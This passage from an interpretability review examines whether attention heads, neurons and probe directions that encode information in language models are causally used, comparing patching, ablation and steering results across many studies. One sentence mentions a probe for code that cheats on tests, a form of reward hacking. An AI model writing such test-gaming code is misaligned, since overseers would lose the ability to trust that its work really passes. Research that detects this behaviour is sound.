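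The patching result could also be explained by a head that only carries the letter of the answer. The two prompts in each pair show the candidate images in opposite orders, so the relational match changes from image A to image B. Patching such a head would therefore shift the choice just as well as patching one that computes the relation, and a head so close to the output could easily be carrying only the letter. The role and divergence pairs avoid this problem because the answer they predict is wrong in both prompts.

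Removing heads provides better evidence of a wider role. Zeroing the three strongest relational heads in Gemma 4 26B reduced the share of its direct choices that were relational from 100% to chance on 30 trials, each shown with the candidate images in both orders. It also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require a whole grid as the answer, more than zeroing three random heads did. The random heads could come from any layer, so the comparison did not control for layer.

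When the model reasoned step by step, it chose the relational match every time, even without the three heads. Heads can therefore be necessary for a direct answer but not when the model writes out its reasoning first.

### Why agreement in one direction is not enough

Yang et al. and Sahin et al. chose heads by their causal effect and then used RSA to describe them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* used patching to find three candidate symbol abstraction heads in the first layer of another model, then used RSA to test whether they encoded roles or words. Assouel, Campbell et al. (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, also used patching to identify heads that locate an object in an image and heads that retrieve its features.

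Results of this kind can show that causal heads encode a variable, but not that every head encoding the variable is causal, because RSA is run only on heads with a measured effect. Suppose that 12 of a model's 1,920 heads change the answer and all 12 encode divergence. Another 100 heads might encode it just as clearly but have no effect, in which case only 12 of the 112 encoding heads, or 11%, would be causal. RSA on the 12 causal heads would not reveal the other 100.

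These findings are therefore compatible with the separation Opiełka and colleagues reported. They ranked all the heads in a model by concept score, so their list could include heads that encode a relation without affecting the answer. Sahin and colleagues could test for the same separation by scoring all 1,920 heads against the copy/alias matrix and patching the highest-scoring ones.

Some of the agreement also follows from how patching works. If two prompts differ only in a word's role and a head produces the same output for both, patching that head between them has no effect. Any head that has an effect must therefore produce outputs that depend on the role in some way. RSA measures how much of the variation in those outputs comes from the role and tests whether the pattern holds for other words. It could have given a negative result, as it did for the toy head that changed the answer but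 had a concept score of zero.

### Choosing components by their responses

To find out whether encoding components are causal, researchers have to choose them without looking at their effects. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *The LLM Language Network*, using a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the non-words. A unit is a single number in the residual stream after one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them. The method is not RSA, because it compares the sizes of responses rather than measuring similarities between them, but like RSA it doesn't use the model's answers.

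In all ten models tested, removing the selected units harmed language performance much more than removing random ones. Removing 0.125% of units caused a clear drop on three sets of language tests. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1% of units were removed, but still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were removed.

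In this case, a unit's response to language did predict a causal role. But the contrast between sentences and non-words is very broad, and may pick out units that the model uses for almost all text processing. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand any written task, so they could not show that the damage was specific to language. They also drew their random units from the rest of the model without matching them by layer.

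Narrower contrasts were less successful at identifying specialised units. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic seemed to be specialised for reasoning in three of ten models. Units that responded more to false-belief stories than to stories about outdated photographs seemed to be specialised for social reasoning in four of the ten. In the later study by Jamaa and colleagues, disabling units selected by either contrast did not harm performance on the corresponding task more than disabling randomly selected units.

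The divergence heads may help explain why the belief contrast often fails. If a model uses the same heads for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, subtracting its response to one from its response to the other largely cancels those heads' contribution. The selected units would then reflect other differences between the stories, such as whether they mention people. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and different kinds of component. Researchers could test it by contrasting false beliefs with true ones instead.

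### Choosing heads by similarity to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, selected attention heads by comparing their outputs with a vector v that represents a concept. A head's score is its average cosine similarity to v over a set D of prompts or images that show the concept:

score(l, j) = average of cos(aₗⱼ(p), v) over p in D

They selected the few heads with the highest scores and multiplied their outputs by a number s. Setting s to 0 removes the heads' contributions, and setting it to −1 reverses them.

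For the concept "French", v came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The five selected heads in Gemma 2 2B were all in the later part of the model. On 3,188 French questions, reversing these heads cut the share of French responses from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the autoencoder's direction reduced it to 3.98% at best.

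This is good evidence that heads chosen by what they write can control the language of an answer. But reversing a head removes its contribution and also pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, so the result does not show how much the model normally depends on these heads. Reversing random sets of five heads from the same layers would show how much the selection matters. This control is important because Wang and Veitch found that edits to randomly chosen heads sometimes work as well as edits to selected ones.

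The evidence for a set of "reasoning" heads is weaker. Su and colleagues built the vector v by averaging activations over 100 school maths questions without subtracting an average for other prompts, so v also reflects anything those questions have in common, such as being written in English. Amplifying five heads raised accuracy on the full maths test from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma 7B. The Llama gain is about 11 of the test's 1,319 questions, even after a search for the best multiplier.

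The effect was clearest in a model that labels images, where reversing just three heads per label reduced accuracy on the chosen label to zero, while accuracy across all labels fell much less. However, v for each label was the row of the model's output matrix that calculates that label's score. A head whose output points along v raises the score directly, unless a later step changes its contribution, so the selection method already measured part of each head's causal effect.

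Opiełka and colleagues' concept score does not use the output matrix, so it is a more independent way to choose heads before testing their effects.

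## Readable information that does not control the answer: arithmetic heads and probe features

Probes also let researchers choose parts of a model without looking at their effects, but a probe can read information that the model does not use, or even succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label in place of its part of speech, so a probe could learn the labels only word by word. A small neural-network probe scored 92.8% on the random labels and 97.3% on the real ones, while a linear probe scored 71.2% and 97.2%. To test what the model uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing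 the more common answer. Removing that information left the accuracy of BERT's word predictions at 94%.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar gap among neurons, the single numbers that make up a word's vector. They ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT in three ways. A ranking from a probe that models each neuron's values as a bell curve was the best at finding small sets of neurons from which a probe could predict tense, number or gender. A simpler ranking used the difference between a neuron's average values on two groups of words, such as past-tense and present-tense words. It was usually worse for probing, but changing its top-ranked neurons was more likely to turn a word such as "sleeps" into "slept". Both rankings measure encoding, so how well encoding predicts which neurons the model uses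 depends on how researchers measure it.

### Four tests of an arithmetic head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads in three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The questions covered arithmetic, number comparisons, properties of numbers such as whether they are odd or even, dates, and clock times.

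| Test | Experiment | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero at every token | The model needs the head for the task |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its original output at some of the tokens | The model needs the head's output at those tokens |
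| Transfer | Move the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The head carries the computation in a form that works elsewhere |

For each model and type of question, Quirke selected five heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others. Quirke then used the classifier to test what those heads encode. This is a weaker requirement than a high concept score.

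### Moving "addition" between clock questions

In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for clock questions lowered the log-probability of the right answer to those questions by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The drop was at most 0.486 nats for every other type of question. The top-ranked head is in the first layer. After removing it, Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring its output in the second half of the prompt, but only 6% by restoring it at the answer.

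One might conclude that this head tells the rest of the model whether to add or subtract. To see how the transfer test checks this, take two questions:

- "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" (7:00)
- "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" (3:00)

If the head carries "addition", moving its output from the first prompt into the second should make "7:00" more likely. In Quirke's experiment, moving the head's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable.

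The control experiment moves the head's output between two prompts that both require subtraction, so there is no addition to transfer. For example, the source could be "What time is it 2 hours before 9:00?", whose answer is also 7:00. The source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than before.

The head's output therefore raises the source answer at least as much when it comes from a subtraction prompt. Subtracting the control's effect leaves 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129, so none of the increase can be attributed to addition. Wrong and even impossible answers also became more likely, which suggests the patch carries over general content from the source prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, because its input contains only the prompt's tokens and no results from earlier layers.

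Despite this control, the head may still carry some information about addition. A small effect specific to addition could be hidden by the larger general effect, especially with only 25 questions of each type and no error estimates for these averages.

### Heads that repair the damage but do not transfer

The same thing happened with the other heads Quirke tested this way, and the table gives examples. A repair above 100% means the answer ended up slightly more probable than before the removal.

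| Model and questions | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in the source answer after transfer, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, number properties | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, layer 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons, layer 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126, with a similar shift in the control |

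Some of the near-zero effects may arise because the source and target prompts are so similar. They share a template and a list of possible answers, and differ mainly in a word such as "largest" or "smallest". A head that registers only that the prompt is a comparison question could be necessary, readable and repairable, yet produce the same output in both prompts, so moving that output from one to the other would change nothing.

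The classifier results support this explanation for at least one head. The classifier identified the type of question 91% of the time using all five Mistral comparison heads together. It identified the requested comparison only 4% of the time using the leading head alone. That head encodes the task broadly, but there is no evidence that it encodes the specific computation Quirke tried to transfer.

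A fairer candidate is a Llama head from which the classifier could identify the requested number property 92% of the time, but restoring this head repaired the damage only at the answer tokens. When Quirke moved the outputs of all five selected heads, including this one, from the second half of the prompt, the source answer rose by 0.160 nats and the model's preferred answer changed on just 1.3% of prompts.

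Random heads from the same layers separated the types of question at least as well as the selected heads did. Ranking heads by how well the task can be read from them would therefore have been a poor way to find the necessary ones.

### What the positive controls establish

Quirke ran the full transfer test, with matched controls, in about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, covering every model and every type at least once. The tests did not include MLPs or larger groups of heads.

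A negative result is more convincing if the same method can find a transferable state where one is known to exist. Quirke therefore added a function vector to Qwen's residual stream. On comparison prompts that did not specify what to do, success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the vector never produced the intended answer.

This limits what we can conclude from the failed transfers. Quirke's test required the heads to override an explicit instruction. The function vector could not do this even though it clearly carries a task, so a head could also carry a computation and still fail the test.

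A second control used a small transformer that Quirke trained three times to add and subtract, each time from a different random initialisation. In one run, the model formed a compact state for the requested operation. Changing that state raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control intervention. The method can therefore override an instruction in principle, but the state was in the residual stream of a toy model. Neither control shows that the test would detect a computation carried by an attention head in a full-size model. Some heads pass a related test, since Sahin and colleagues transferred the divergence signal between stories and programs.

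Quirke also looked for a transferable direction in longer calculations of the form (a ± b) × c. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. With 32 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. In the multiplication version, steering one way hardly changed the output, so that failure is less informative.

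### Splitting a truthfulness probe into features

A probe's direction can combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Su and colleagues used to get the direction for "French". This one splits the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 directions, called features.

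The model, instructed to answer incorrectly, judged factual statements by replying "True" or "False". The probe still gave a random true statement a higher score than a random false one 98% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe's, and again by a gradient, which measures how quickly the logit difference between "True" and "False" changes with the feature's activity. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared 12 members, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

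They removed groups of 16 features and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how much the probe's reading changed relative to its original value.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the behaviour ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
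| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a side effect of garbled output. Features high in both rankings flipped the answer about twice as often as those at the top of either ranking, but barely moved the probe. Only the group that Tiwari and colleagues chose by alignment and activity together strongly moved both the answer and the probe.

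A feature contributes to the probe's reading in proportion to its alignment multiplied by its activity. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activity 0 contributes nothing, while one with alignment 0.2 and activity 10 contributes 2. Tiwari and colleagues found the most important contributors by training a set of weights to reproduce the probe's reading from few features. Only three of the 16 features chosen this way were also in the top 16 of the probe ranking.

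This selection did not use the model's answers, yet removing these features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. So in this case the probe detected something that affects the model's behaviour. The geometry of the probe's direction was misleading only because it did not account for how active the features were.

The behaviour ranking has the same weakness. It uses the gradient alone, unlike attribution patching, so a feature that is almost never active can rank near the top even though removing it has no effect. The small overlap between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes truth in one set of features and uses another. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's activation would give a better comparison.

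The gap was also smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings. There, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing 28 features that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 8.5%.

It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Much of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers still flipped more often, at a rate of 12.1% compared with 4.4% for "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the removal did not make the model more honest. The features might only promote the word "True", which researchers could check by having the model answer with arbitrary letters.

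These results all come from one layer of one model. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe in Qwen3 8B for code that cheats on tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so removing features could reveal little about what the probe was detecting.

### A readable direction and a risky choice

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one, which economists call the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They wrote pairs of prompts, one with a gain or loss still open and the other with it already settled, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer 18 over 756 pairs to get a direction. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked the model to make a bet or an investment.

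Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the last token while the model answered these betting and investment prompts, where it had to name a stake from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive doses push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open".

| Dose | Mean change in stake, in francs | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
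| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. The stake rose slightly with both positive and negative doses, so there is no sign that the direction controls it. The evidence is less clear for the risk level, which rose with the negative dose and, from +75 upwards, fell further with each increase. A weak causal effect would look like this, but the changes are less than a tenth of a point and have no error estimates.

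Walsh and Barkett argue that the doses were not simply too small, because reversing the sign of even a weak push should reverse its effect. But noise can hide this reversal if the push changes few answers. A median change of zero shows only that at most half of the answers rose and at most half fell. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different stakes would detect effects too small to change the number it writes.

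The settled and open versions of the betting and investment prompts naturally differed by 137 along the direction on average. If the doses use the same scale, the largest slightly exceeded this difference, which makes it a more realistic test than steering with ten times a concept vector. But changing only the last token leaves the original story at all the earlier tokens, where later heads can read it.

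The model also had trouble when asked directly whether scenarios were open or settled, labelling only 52% correctly without steering. Steering at +100 raised the share it called settled from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Both shifts went the expected way, although Walsh and Barkett used a slightly different steering direction here and accidentally repeated the instructions in some prompts. The model's difficulty in reporting whether a loss is settled may help explain why this information has little influence on its bets.

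### When an intervention fails

An intervention on readable information can fail because the model does not use the information, or because the researchers chose the wrong type, size, site or direction of edit. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 neurons associated with grammatical gender in Spanish, the model made errors on only 1% of words. When they shifted the same neurons towards the average for the other gender, the model made errors on 49% of words, and on 37% it produced the right word in the wrong gender. This shows that later layers can respond to these neurons, but the shift was up to eight times the natural difference, so the result probably exaggerates their ordinary role.

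In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a fixed dose had exactly zero effect in two of seven runs. Scaling the dose to each model's activations removed the zeros, but the new effects were small for samples of 60 prompts and did not grow steadily with the dose, so they were not good evidence of a causal role either.

Too strong a push can also make a real effect disappear from the average. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong push may make a model favour one answer letter regardless of its meaning. Suppose "A" means "cooperate" in half of the prompts and "defect" in the other half. If the push makes the model always answer "A", it may change many answers but leave the rate of cooperation at 50%. Counting the letters as well as the choices would reveal the problem.

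The layer where information is easiest to read can differ from the layer where intervening works best. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares how well probing and steering work at each layer of speech models. For speakers' gender in the Whisper model, probing worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the two rankings of layers were uncorrelated (ρ = 0.004). For speakers' age in the HuBERT model, probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the rankings were correlated (ρ = 0.64).

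When adding a direction to a model's state fails to change its output, replacing the whole state can help show whether the problem is the site or the direction. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, which reasons in writing before each move through a grid. Adding a direction for a particular move over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing the entire state of those tokens with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The site therefore influences the action, but the single direction misses most of what affects the action there.

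The probe in that study measured how decided the model was, while the intervention tried to change which move it chose. The intervention's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe found. Okcu and colleagues rightly caution that the result does not show the information is causally unused.

The two kinds of edit can be read together:

| Whole state at the site | Single direction | Likely interpretation |
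|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | No effect | The direction misses what matters at this site |
| No effect | No effect | The site may be wrong, or the model may have the same information elsewhere |
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The direction may be part of the mechanism, if the dose is natural |
| No effect | Changes the answer | The edit may use a dormant pathway |

A direction may also predict behavior too inaccurately for its removal to have much effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested removing directions that predicted whether models would change their answers. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the lowest score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. But the directions came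 from three different models, so the comparison cannot establish how accurate a probe must be for removing its direction to have an effect.

Researchers sometimes attribute steering's failure to the way the information is encoded. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a probe that recognised a failure state in medical question answering with 81.5% accuracy, although steering did not correct the failures. The logit lens reached only 58.6%, and the researchers suggest that the information is not aligned with the model's output. In Nadaf's experiments, however, steering sometimes worked even when the lens could not recover the answer at any layer, which counts against this as a general explanation.

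Removing too much information can make unused information look necessary. To remove grammatical relations from BERT, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from its 768-dimensional vectors. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it further, to 4.7%. A more precise method gave much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. It deleted only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random ones.

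Imprecise removal is less of a problem for the result on phrase boundaries. If deleting the information along with other material does no damage, the model probably does not need any of it at that layer, though it may have used it earlier. A removal that does no damage is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to steer along one direction.

A failed steering experiment can still be informative if researchers vary the conditions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports 11,556 generations from an attempt to control how errors in a model's written reasoning affect its answers. The researchers varied the dose, layer and dataset, and compared the steering direction with four random ones. For one type of behaviour, steering changed none of 726 cases, which puts the true rate of change below about 0.4%. For another type, they had only 66 cases at each dose, too few for a firm conclusion.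 Some effects appeared when they combined several directions at large doses, so the failure of one direction did not rule out a causal role for the others.
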